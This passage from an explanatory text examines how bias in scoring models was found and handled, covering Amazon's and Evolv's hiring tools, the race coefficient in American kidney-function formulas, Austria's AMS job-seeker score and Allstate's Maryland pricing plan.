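The specialists may have found the bias by reading the models, and the detail about particular words makes this plausible. They could also have found it by comparing scores or testing altered CVs. They may have combined methods, for example by first noticing a gap between men and women and then looking for the words that caused it.

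Finding the bias led Amazon to edit the terms. There is much less evidence that the bias led Amazon to end the project, because the sources also said the tool barely worked. The sources are anonymous, and they were explaining a decision that executives had made. A memo from 2016 or 2017 might show how much the bias mattered to those executives, but none has become public.

Outcome testing would very probably have found the bias, provided that the testers compared men with women. Checking how well the models predicted Amazon's past hiring decisions might not have been enough, because if recruiters had hired fewer women, a model that marked down the word "women's" would have matched their decisions more often. Recruiters reviewing the recommended candidates would have found the other problem, that many were unqualified. Amazon would therefore probably have ended the project even if nobody had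 looked at the weights of individual words.

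## Two other hiring models: commuting distance and the name Jared

Writers on hiring software often tell two shorter stories alongside Amazon's. In the first, Xerox decided not to judge applicants by how far they lived from work, because distance could stand in for race. In the second, an audit of a CV-screening program showed that it favoured people called Jared and people who had played lacrosse at high school. If both stories are accurate, someone in each case noticed what the model rewarded and acted before the fault kept anyone from getting a job.

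### Who left out the commute

The Xerox story first appeared in Joseph Walker's *Meet the New Boss*, in the Wall Street Journal on 20 September 2012. Xerox ran call centres for other companies, and it lost the $5,000 it spent on training each employee who quit too soon. It had left the hiring for 48,700 call-centre jobs to software from Evolv, a San Francisco start-up. Applicants took a 30-minute test, the program rated them red, yellow or green, and Xerox hired mostly those rated green.

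Evolv tested applicants, tracked how they did in the job, and drew up a profile of the ideal worker, who was creative but not too inquisitive, used between one and four social networks, had reliable transport and lived near the job. Walker reports that Evolv had found that people who lived farther away were more likely to quit, but left distance out of its scoring in the United States "because it could be linked to race".

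So the supplier, Evolv, chose not to score commuting distance, and Walker doesn't say that Xerox had any part in the decision. Don Peck, who interviewed two of Evolv's managers, also writes in the Atlantic (December 2013) that distance was "never factored into the score". A blog copied part of his article as *Hiring in the new brave world. People analytics* (2013). Neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up, so scoring distance could have broken equal-opportunity rules. In the United States, Evolv also refused to score marital status, motherhood and church membership.

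A third article seems to contradict this. MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013) says "a short commute is a must" for Xerox's applicants. The magazine was summarising what Evolv had learned from employee records, and it probably mistook those findings for the scoring rule. But what Evolv scored may also have changed over time. *When the Hiring Boss Is an Algorithm* (2012), a blog's copy of an online comment signed by an Evolv psychologist, says the company kept adjusting its questions and weights as new data arrived.

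None of these accounts describes Evolv scoring distance and then removing it, and no one dropped the model. The trial had cut the number of people leaving by a fifth, and Peoria Public Radio (2013) reported in December that Xerox still credited the new methods with better hiring and lower turnover. By then, according to Peck, some managers wanted to hire the top scorers without interviewing them.

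Leaving out distance probably reduced the accuracy of Evolv's predictions, though not by much. In a 2013 press release, Evolv said that employees with a commute of five miles or less stayed in the job 20% longer. It called the importance of commuting a "myth", because offices within walking distance of shops and daycare kept their staff 58% longer than the least walkable ones. That comparison is of little use for choosing between applicants, who would all work at the same office.

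### A clean score and an unequal result

Peck reports that Evolv still told some clients how far away applicants lived, a detail most retellings omit. He doesn't say whether Xerox was one of them. The detail matters because a manager who has this information can use it even if the model doesn't.

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to a call centre, and 60% of each group pass the test. Among those who pass, 25% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants live more than ten miles away. A manager who sees the distances rejects everyone who lives that far away.

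| | White applicants | Black applicants | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Pass and get the job | 45% | 33% | 0.73 |

American regulators use a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*: a hiring method may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Here the test easily meets that threshold, but the hiring does not. Someone who read the model or tested only its scores would find nothing wrong.

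The profile included reliable transport, which probably depends partly on income and on where a person lives, so Evolv may also have kept part of the effect of distance. Walker doesn't say whether Evolv scored transport.

Kenexa, another supplier, knew the same fact and made the opposite choice. IBM was buying the company for $1.3 billion, and it had tested 30 million applicants in the previous year. Kenexa asked applicants for call-centre and fast-food jobs how long their commute would be, and gave lower scores to those with longer commutes. It could have defended this, because American law allows a hiring criterion that screens out more of one race if the employer can show that it predicts success in the job, and in both companies' data distance predicted who would quit. Evolv's decision was therefore a judgement about legal risk, and Kenexa evidently judged that risk differently.

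### How Xerox got the credit

Later writers attributed the decision to Evolv's customer rather than to Evolv. Rieke and Bogen (2018) write in *Help Wanted*, a report by the research group Upturn on hiring software, that an employer found distance to be the most important variable in how long workers stayed, and that it correlated strongly with race. Their note adds that Xerox, working with Evolv, "ended up removing the variable from its model". The note cites Walker, who says none of this. In his article, personality is the most important factor, a connection between distance and race "could" exist, and Evolv never used the variable in its American scores.

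A Ford Foundation article about the data scientist Cathy O'Neil says that Xerox itself noticed that people with long commutes tended to live in poorer neighbourhoods, and "adjusted the formula". O'Neil praises the company for its willingness to do so. In the original account, a supplier was being cautious about employment law, but here the employer acts out of conscience. The management writer Herminia Ibarra, in *Hiring and big data*, stays closer to the original, giving distance as an example of a predictor so troubling that companies don't use it.

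### The screener that liked Jared

The other story comes from Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer quoted by Quartz in October 2018. A client of his was considering a CV-screening tool but held back from using it after an audit found that its two strongest signals were the name Jared and having played high-school lacrosse. The published accounts name neither the client nor the company selling the tool, and no audit report has come out. They also omit the type of model, the number of CVs it was trained on, and how the auditors found the two signals.

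A made-up example shows how easily a name can rise to the top. Suppose the company trains a simple Bayes model, like the one in the Amazon example, on the CVs of 200 employees, 100 of whom their managers rated as good. Three of the 200 are called Jared, and all three are among the good ones. The model adds one to every count, so that it never divides by zero:

weight of "Jared" = ln((3 + 1) / (0 + 1)) = 1.39

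This lifts a CV with a 50% chance of success to 80%. A skill that really helps, listed by 60 of the good employees and 40 of the others, gets a weight of ln(61 / 41) = 0.40, which lifts the same CV only to 60%.

If names had nothing to do with performance, there would still be a 12% chance that all three Jareds fell into the good half. CVs contain many uncommon words. If 1,000 such words each appeared on exactly three CVs, about 120 would appear only on good ones by chance, and all of these would outrank the useful skill. On this explanation, the link the model learned between the name Jared and good performance was a coincidence.

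Rieke and Bogen give a different explanation, using the case to illustrate how a model can learn from biased judgements of who is successful. If managers gave better ratings to men from wealthy families, a model could learn their preference through a first name and a sport. OnLabor, a labour law blog, states as fact that the tool was selecting for affluent white men.

The company could have told the two explanations apart by scoring another 200 employees. If the pattern was a coincidence, it would mostly disappear, and the model's accuracy would fall. If it came from a preference the managers shared, it would show up again, and deleting the two words would not remove it, as in the Amazon example.

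Later accounts all rest on one lawyer's anecdote, but they differ on how much the two signals mattered. Rieke and Bogen call them "strong signals of success", while the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), says they did the most to determine predicted performance. *High Tech Hiring*, on a law journal's website, takes the story from Upturn's report, which took it from Quartz.

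### Why audits of hiring models stay private

Lawyers probably see many more findings like this than the public does. Matthew Camardella, a lawyer who checks whether companies comply with equal-opportunity law, told Walker that more and more companies were asking him to evaluate hiring software. He thought larger data sets increased the risk because they contain more statistical relationships that could unintentionally screen out a protected group.

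Such a lawyer's findings normally stay with the client. In the United States, attorney–client privilege generally lets a company keep legal advice secret even in a lawsuit. The company also has good reason to say nothing, since a written finding that its software favoured men would help any woman it had rejected to sue. Girouard could tell his story safely because he left out the names.

Contracts between suppliers and employers have a similar effect. Jim Meyerle, one of Evolv's founders, told Peck that the company had studied factors such as marital status for clients abroad and that some of these factors had produced "startling results". He wouldn't say more, citing client confidentiality. Suppliers also keep their models secret. Many claim to test for bias, but the ACLU points out that outsiders can't check this while the software is proprietary.

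Lawsuits could make some of this public, but rejected applicants rarely sue. Rieke and Bogen quote the law professor Pauline Kim, who writes that an applicant trying to prove a model was biased would need both the model and its training data, and that the model's makers would probably claim both as proprietary. The government also brings few cases. In the 2017 financial year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, received 84,254 complaints and filed 184 lawsuits. Only 30 of the lawsuits concerned systemic discrimination, the kind that a biased hiring model would produce.

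Some suppliers do pay for audits and talk about them. According to the trade publication HR Brew, the testing company pymetrics hired Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, whose team spent three months in 2020 examining the data that went into its models and checking the results against the four-fifths rule. Humanly, which makes a recruiting chatbot, has an outside firm check the bot's vocabulary for offensive language, which it also calls an audit. A New York City law of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a yearly bias audit. The summary gives success rates by sex and race, so it can show that a tool favours men, but not that it does so by giving credit for playing lacrosse.

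The findings that become public are probably not typical. A lawyer can tell an absurd story about an unnamed program without hurting anyone, but revealing a serious finding about an identifiable employer would break a confidence and might start a lawsuit. Other insiders speak in general terms. In *AI + Hiring*, an interview by the law firm Orrick, the journalist Hilke Schellmann recalls a former senior official of the Commission saying in 2018 that she couldn't sleep because of hiring algorithms, whose measures of productivity she feared might discriminate. The official's alarm suggests that there was something to find, but it isn't a case that anyone can check.

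### The four questions for both stories

**Was the model transparent?** Evolv's staff knew which facts about a person predicted success and could discuss them one by one, so they could read at least part of their model. Nobody has described the type of model used in either case. The auditors of the Jared tool may have read its weights or used a post-hoc explanation that ranked its inputs.

Inspection probably found the fault in the Jared tool, in the loose sense that somebody saw a list of what the model rewarded. Objecting to a first name required no statistics. The problem with commuting distance was harder to see, because an employer can sensibly want short commutes and the weight itself doesn't show a connection to race. Evolv's objection came from knowing how American cities are laid out, and Evolv could have raised it on seeing distance in a list of possible inputs, before training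 anything.

The evidence that the finding caused the decision is better for Evolv than for Amazon's tool or the pneumonia network, because the company's reason appeared in print while its policy was in force. But Evolv had an interest in looking careful to customers who feared lawsuits, and its decision was a small one, since it left out one input and carried on. Girouard's client made a larger decision, but Girouard tells us only the order of events. The client may also have disliked the price or preferred another product.

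**Would outcome testing or ordinary review have led to the same decision?** If the distance score did serious harm, comparing success rates by race would have exposed it, and so would a lawyer's review of the inputs. Checking only how well the score predicted who stayed would have supported keeping distance in the model.

A tester could have found the preference for the name Jared without access to the model. Researchers have long tested human recruiters by sending employers matching CVs under different names. A review that Rieke and Bogen cite, covering experiments from 1989 to 2015, found that white applicants got 36% more callbacks than equally qualified African Americans. The same test works on software. A tester who tried typically white and typically Black names might well have found a general preference for one group, but would have needed luck to try Jared and more luck to try lacrosse.

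## The race coefficient in kidney formulas, 1999 to 2023

Evolv kept race out of its scores by dropping an input that might stand in for it, whereas American kidney researchers included race openly. In 1999 they published a formula for estimating kidney function that gave Black patients a higher result than other people with the same blood test, and laboratories across the United States adopted a version of it. Anyone could read the number in the formula that raised the result. Specialists removed that number more than twenty years later, and journal articles and policy notices from the time describe how.

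### How laboratories estimate kidney function

Doctors assess kidney function by the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Levey, Coresh and colleagues (2006), in *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values*, put the average at about 130 for healthy young men and 120 for healthy young women, falling by about 1 a year after age 40. A rate below 60 for three months or more counts as chronic kidney disease.

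A hospital can measure the kidneys' filtration rate by giving the patient a substance such as iothalamate and tracking how fast it passes into the urine. This is impractical for routine care, so laboratories estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. Creatinine levels also depend on muscle mass, among other things, so the formulas include factors such as age and sex.

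The 1999 formula was based on data from 1,628 kidney patients in a trial of low-protein diets and strict blood-pressure control. According to *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999), the researchers fitted a regression to 1,070 of the patients and tested it on the other 558. They used stepwise regression, which adds or drops inputs according to how much each improves the fit. Six inputs remained: creatinine, age, sex, two other blood measurements and whether the patient was Black.

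Laboratories took up a shorter version with four inputs. Levey and colleagues give it in this form, with creatinine in milligrams per decilitre:

GFR = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 0.742 [if female] × 1.212 [if Black]

So the well-known multiplier of 1.212 belongs to the shorter version. The six-input equation used 1.18.

In 2009 a research group that included Levey fitted a new equation to 8,254 people from ten studies. For men with creatinine above 0.9, it is

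GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 [if Black]

Both models predict the logarithm of GFR, so adding a coefficient multiplies the predicted GFR. The 2009 model adds 0.148 for a Black patient, which multiplies the estimate by e^0.148, or 1.159.

For a man of 59 with a creatinine level of 3.5, the two equations give:

| Equation | Result if he is not Black | Result if he is Black |
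|---|---|---|
| Four-input version of the 1999 equation | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| 2009 equation | 18.0 | 20.9 |

The difference affected access to transplants. Adults in the United States start to build up waiting time for a donated kidney when their GFR is 20 or less or when they start dialysis, and more waiting time gives them higher priority. A white man with a result of 18.0 would qualify at once, but a Black man of the same age with the same blood test would have a result of 20.9 and would not. A white man of that age would need a lower creatinine level, about 3.1, to get a result of 20.9.

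The Black patient's result would not reach 20 until the figure without the multiplier had fallen to 17.3. If that figure fell by two points a year, he would reach 20 about 16 months later than a white man with identical blood tests, or 21 months later under the older equation.

### Why the researchers included race

In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had a higher GFR on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. Without a race term, the formula would have underestimated their GFR on average. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, says that investigators attributed the difference to greater muscle mass. Their explanation was a guess about the cause of a real pattern, like the doctors' explanation of the asthma coefficient.

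The evidence for the first estimate of the difference was weak. Only 197 of the 1,628 patients in the 1999 study were African American, and Levey and colleagues write that staff assigned ethnicity "without explicit criteria, probably by examination of skin color". The 2009 study had 2,601 Black participants, and its multiplier was 1.159, down from 1.212.

Researchers also questioned the muscle explanation early. In 2008 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, compared creatinine and body composition in more than 3,000 dialysis patients. HealthDay's *Muscle Mass May Not Explain High Creatinine in Black Kidney Patients* reported the study as a challenge to a widely held belief. A 2013 paper by Flamant and colleagues argued for a lower multiplier for African Europeans than for African Americans, so the size of the adjustment may depend on which Black people a study recruits rather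 than being the same for all Black patients.

### Objections and replies

Eneanya, Yang and Reese questioned the use of race in kidney formulas in a 2019 JAMA article. In 2020 Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones published "Hidden in Plain Sight", a review of race adjustments in formulas from several branches of medicine. The critics argued that race is a social category that groups together people of very different ancestry and build, and that the adjustment harmed patients. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* lists the possible harms as missed early disease, late referral to kidney specialists and transplant teams, and continued use of drugs that can damage the kidneys.

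Those who urged caution warned of errors in the other direction. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that dropping the multiplier would classify 981,038 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. Earlier diagnosis could help people who had the disease. Others would get a diagnosis they didn't need, and doctors might deny them treatments that are unsafe for people with poor kidney function.

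The dispute was partly about which estimates were closer to the truth, and researchers could test that. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared three versions of the creatinine equation in 4,050 people whose GFR researchers had measured directly, 579 of them Black. The table shows the typical (median) error:

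| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier leaves the other numbers in the equation unchanged, so all of the resulting error falls on Black patients. Refitting the equation without the multiplier adjusts those numbers and spreads the error over both groups. The gap between the two groups' errors was 3.2 points with the multiplier and about 7.6 points under either version without it. Inker and colleagues also varied the weight given to Black participants from none to all when they fitted the new equation, which changed the size of each group's error but not the gap.

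These results support one of the critics' claims, that the multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. But a further analysis, which allowed for differences in how the studies measured GFR, found no error for Black participants under the 2009 equation. By this analysis, removing race made the estimates less equal between groups. The errors were small compared with the formulas' ordinary imprecision. Under all three versions, 85% to 90% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured rate.

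The study is also a poor guide to what happens near the transplant limit. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, and the average for all 579 was 84. The 1999 and 2009 studies included more people with advanced kidney disease, but the researchers had used those people's data to fit the multiplier.

The new equation also costs some people waiting time. For a man with high creatinine it is

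GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age

The man of 59 now gets 19.3 whatever his race, so he qualifies. But a white man of the same age whose result was 19 under the 2009 equation now gets 20.3, so he has to wait until his kidneys get worse.

A second blood test, for cystatin C, would reduce the problem. The kidneys also filter this protein, and the existing equation that uses it alone has never included race. Inker and colleagues found that equations combining cystatin C with creatinine were more accurate than equations using creatinine alone and had a smaller gap between racial groups, even when they left out race. Few laboratories offered the cystatin C test routinely.

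### The decision to remove race

Before the specialists agreed on a replacement, some hospitals and other institutions deleted the multiplier and reported the non-Black figure for every patient. Inker and colleagues note that nobody had checked this method's accuracy against measured GFR, and in their own test it had the largest error for Black patients.

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force on 2 July 2020. On 22 September Senators Elizabeth Warren, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Barbara Lee asked a federal health agency to review formulas that use race. In March 2021 the two kidney organisations called for equations without race that every American laboratory would use. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the task force considered 26 approaches and recommended the new creatinine equation and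 wider use of cystatin C.

Four people who wrote the 2021 paper, including Inker and Eneanya, also sat on the task force. Levey also co-wrote the paper. So the people who removed the coefficient included one of its critics and one of the researchers who had fitted it. They knew the evidence well, but some of them were judging an equation they had helped to make.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations were fair because they led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. He cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults.

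The main reply is that the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, so a formula that leads to a late diagnosis may harm them more than one that leads to an early diagnosis. This is a judgement about consequences, which comparing estimated with measured GFR can't settle.

In Europe, by contrast, the laboratories' professional federation still supports the 2009 equation without the Black multiplier, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes. This keeps the estimates accurate for most European patients, but it had the largest error of any version for Black participants in the 2021 test.

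### Giving patients back their waiting time

Changing the formula helped new patients but did not correct the records of Black patients whose waiting time had started late. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets the rules for American transplants. Its *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records that its board banned race-based calculations in June 2022. On 5 December 2022 the board voted unanimously to correct past waiting times, and the policy took effect on 5 January 2023.

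According to the *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, which ran the network, every kidney transplant programme had to review its list by 3 January 2024, tell its patients before and after the review, and apply for corrections. Organ Donation Alliance's *Quality Corner* (2023) says programmes needed evidence of an old result above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race coefficient. The 59-year-old man with 20.9 would have qualified from the date of his blood test.

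By June 2025, 21,119 people had received wait-time corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) gives the total as 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years each. AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of these patients had received a kidney.

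Khazanchi and colleagues, who published these figures in March 2026, compared transplant rates before and after the policy. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined slowly at the same pace. The policy probably caused the rise, given the comparison with other candidates, but the ban on race-based calculations only six months earlier may also have contributed.

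Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some had no sign of kidney disease in their records until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. Others had lost the evidence. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital:

| What had happened by April 2024 | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a correction | 109 |
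| Did not have the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The gains at this hospital ranged from one month to 21 years. The 21-year correction must go back to the formula's first years, and was possible only because someone had kept the blood test result.

Khazanchi told AP that Black patients who joined the list more recently should ask whether they also qualify for extra time. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

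### More than twenty years in plain view

The race coefficient was public. The 1999 abstract lists "nonblack ethnicity" among the factors associated with a lower GFR, and the National Kidney Foundation's *MDRD Study Equation*, a web page for clinicians, includes "1.212 [if Black]" in the formula. A doctor without training in statistics could see that race changed the result and work out by how much.

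The coefficient stayed in use for years after criticism of it began. Researchers had described how crudely staff recorded race by 2006 and had challenged the muscle explanation by 2008. But these were kidney specialists debating whether the number was right and what caused it, so the natural response was a better number, which the 2009 equation provided. To someone who saw the multiplier as a correction for a known error, including it was a sign of careful work.

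From 2019 the criticism came from a wider group, including doctors in other specialties, community campaigners and members of Congress. They asked whether a formula should use race at all and what happened to patients when it did. Making the multiplier more precise could not resolve that objection. The political climate probably helped too. In August 2020, a few months after the murder of George Floyd, the kidney researcher Neil Powe published an article called "Black Kidney Function Matters".

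The 2021 team fitted its new creatinine equation, which left out race, to the same ten studies as the 2009 equation, so better data did not cause the change. The researchers could have left race out in 2009, and in 2012 the same group published the cystatin C equation without it.

Later accounts sometimes get the number or its origin wrong. The pharmacists' review gives the 2009 multiplier as 1.59 in one place, which would raise a result of 18 to 28.6. AP says that in 1999 someone modified an equation to adjust Black people's results, partly because of a false theory about creatinine. But the 1999 paper describes a new equation, and race entered it through a statistical procedure. The theory may be why the researchers tried race as an input, but the size of the multiplier came from their measurements.

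### The kidney formulas and the four questions

The equations fit on one line, and a patient with a calculator could check a result. But most people saw the result on a laboratory report and had no reason to look up the formula.

Critics could see from the equation that race raised the result and by how much, so they could work out its effect on a patient near the limit of 20. Opponents and defenders of the coefficient read the same number but disagreed about whether it was a fault, whereas nobody defends giving credit for the name Jared.

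The evidence that the objection caused the removal is stronger than in any of the earlier cases. The kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider race, and the transplant network cited the race term's effect as its reason for correcting waiting times. Both are recorded in documents from the time of the decisions. But doctors had been able to read the coefficient since 1999, so that alone can't explain its removal in 2021.

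The usual outcome tests would probably have supported keeping the coefficient. It had been included because it made the estimates fit measured GFR better, and in 2021 the equation with it still had the smallest gap in error between Black and non-Black patients. Comparing how long Black and white patients waited for a transplant would have shown a difference, but that difference has many causes and would not have pointed to the formula. Someone without access to the equation could have found the race term by entering the same blood test twice and changing only the patient's race. They would still have had to decide whether the difference in results was a correction or a mistake.

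## Employment, insurance and welfare models read by officials and outsiders, 2014 to 2026

The kidney researchers published a formula that included a number for race, and in 2018 Austria's public employment agency published one that included numbers for sex, age and care duties. The agency planned to use its formula when deciding how to help unemployed people. Insurance regulators in Maryland and journalists in Amsterdam also got an unusually close look at models that scored members of the public. None of these three models went into regular use in those places, and court rulings, regulatory filings and council debates help explain why.

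### Austria's score for job-seekers

The Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS) finds work and training for unemployed people in Austria. In *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, Bachberger-Strolz traces the idea of scoring job seekers to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the agency's budget and officials wanted to spend it more selectively. The resulting system, AMAS, would estimate each person's chance of finding work and place them in a high, medium or low group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the group determined which kinds of support a person could get.

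*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the model, a logistic regression built by the Vienna research firm Synthesis Forschung, where all three worked. The model estimates the chance that someone will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and puts anyone above 66% in the high group. It also estimates the chance of at least 180 days in the next two years, and puts anyone below 25% in the low group. Everyone else goes in the middle group.

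Holl and colleagues print the seven-month equation for people who have just lost their jobs and have complete insurance records for the past four years. It has a starting number of 0.10 and 22 coefficients, including these:

| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
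| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Worked less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Registered as unemployed in three or four of those years | +1.98 |

The model's starting point is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, little schooling, good health and a steady job history in services, who lives in a district with plenty of work. His chance is 52%. A woman who matches him in everything else gets 49%, or 45% if she has care duties, such as looking after a child. A woman with care duties who is 50 or over gets 29%.

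Care duties don't change a man's score. Holl and colleagues don't explain why, but their count of 81,000 possible combinations of characteristics confirms it, because the total would be 108,000 if care duties also counted for men.

The largest coefficient gives people who have often been unemployed a higher chance, and it raises the young man's chance from 52% to 89%. This looks like a mistake but probably describes the labour market correctly. The likely reason is seasonal work, since many builders and hotel staff lose their jobs every year and get them back.

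Other coefficients would mislead anyone who read them as causal effects. Having taken one of the agency's training courses lowers the score by 0.21, and having received other kinds of support lowers it by 0.43 or 0.57. Advisers probably offer this help to people who are already struggling, so the equation can't show whether it works. This is confounding by treatment in reverse, because the people who received help look worse off than randomly chosen recipients would.

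A lower score can help the person who gets it. If the young man had registered as unemployed in one of the past four years, which adds 0.65, his chance would be 68% and he would go into the high group. A woman with the same record would get 65% and go into the middle group. If the agency spends more on the middle group, she gains from the −0.14 coefficient for women. An older woman might lose if similar coefficients push her into the low group.

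The printed equation was also only a small part of the system. The agency planned separate models for young people, migrants and people with patchy work records, and new estimates at twelve points between the first day of unemployment and the 48th month. With two outcomes to predict, that could mean almost a hundred equations. An annex put online by the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works describes a version with 371 terms, including every pair of characteristics. In such a model, the number for "woman" gives the full effect of being a woman only for those who match the base group in everything else. For other women, a reader would have to add up several terms to find that effect.

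### What the Austrian test results showed

Holl and colleagues also published outcome tests, including these for new cases with complete records:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 270,000 | 170,000 |
| Placed in the high group | 39% | 21% |
| Placed in the low group | 3% | 5% |
| Correct predictions, high group | 80% | 80% |
| Correct predictions, low group | 85% | 84% |

The model placed men in the high group almost twice as often as women, although it was about equally accurate for both. The coefficient of −0.14 is too small to account for most of that gap, so the rest probably comes from characteristics such as occupation and work history. Removing that coefficient, the number critics could most easily quote, would have left much of the gap in place.

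The agency defended the model in a reply that epicenter.works also published, arguing that it already used these characteristics to define target groups for its programmes, that employment history had the strongest influence, and that it had published all the criteria. The printed equation supports the claim about employment history, but being 50 or over lowers a person's score almost as much as having worked less than three quarters of the past four years.

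The comparison with existing programmes is weaker. A programme for people over 50 treats age as a reason to help, whereas a low score could be a reason to spend the money on someone else. The model also predicts who will find work, not who would benefit from a course. *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, examined whether this kind of scoring could make the agency's spending more effective.

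### The ban and the later rulings

On 19 August 2020, a few months before the planned national launch, Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to stop. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the authority objected that the system had no legal basis and found that it made prohibited automated decisions about individuals. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement if they seriously affect someone.

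So the legal dispute depended on how advisers would use the score. Slides for training advisers in April 2020, published by epicenter.works (2020), describe the score as a "second opinion" and leave the decision to advisers, but list exceptions. An agency rule could determine a person's group, for example for young people, and a separate "perspectives check" could overrule the adviser.

The case then went through the courts for five years:

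- In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban.
- In December 2023 the highest administrative court overturned that judgment in the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023). According to the summary on gesetzefinden.at (2023), it found that employment-service law was a clear enough basis for using the data. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* says it called for a fresh review.
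- In 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban for good. It found that advisers always interviewed people first and could change the score, so the system did not make prohibited automated decisions.

By 2026 the courts had approved the agency's system, but it no longer existed. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the agency had to delete all the AMAS data and that the project was definitively over. In May 2022, Eppel and colleagues still described a national launch as planned, so the agency evidently gave up after that.

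Anyone could find the negative coefficients for women, carers and older people by reading the printed model, though the full system was much harder to read. But the coefficients didn't stop the project. The agency published them in October 2018 and went on preparing the launch for almost two years. The authority's objections would have applied equally if the coefficient for women had been +0.14. Publishing the equation may have drawn attention to the project and made a ban more likely, but that is a guess.

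Outcome testing would have led to the same public argument, since the table of results shows the gap between men and women even without the coefficients. The authority based its ban on a legal review of who made the decisions and under which law, so outcome testing wouldn't have led to it.

### Allstate's price plan in Maryland

American states regulate car insurance, and an insurer may have to show a regulator how it sets prices before it can use them. According to a summary on HackerNoon, the insurer Allstate told Maryland's regulators that a new risk analysis showed nearly all of its 93,000 customers there were paying outdated premiums. The company proposed using a "retention model" to move them towards the new prices.

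The Markup (2020), a technology news organisation, investigated Allstate's pricing plan with the consumer group Consumer Reports. Allstate had said that the retention model would keep customers from cancelling over a sudden price rise. When the regulators asked questions, the company sent them thousands of pages, including data on how the plan would change each customer's price. Insurers normally keep such details secret.

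The reporters found the plan in Maryland's public database of filings. According to The Markup's *investigation-allstates-algorithm*, they downloaded the tables as PDF files, converted them into data and published their code. They then looked for patterns in the price changes. They didn't need the model's formula because they were studying how it affected customers.

Under Allstate's plan, customers who already paid high premiums faced rises of up to 20%, while similar customers with cheaper policies faced at most about 5%. Aaron Sankin, one of the reporters, told Marketplace (2020) that tens of thousands of customers deserved a cut according to Allstate's own risk analysis. The Markup's *Texas Drivers Sue Allstate Over Secret Suckers List* (2020) reports that the plan limited cuts to 0.5%.

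Three made-up customers show the effect of these limits:

| Customer | Pays now | Price that fits the risk | Price under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,500 | $3,250 | $3,000 |
| B | $900 | $1,170 | $945 |
| C | $1,200 | $900 | $1,194 |

A and B underpay by the same proportion, but Allstate would collect two thirds of the shortfall from A and only a sixth from B. C should pay $300 less but would get a cut of only $6. If Allstate repeated that half-per-cent cut at every renewal, C would reach the right price after 58 renewals.

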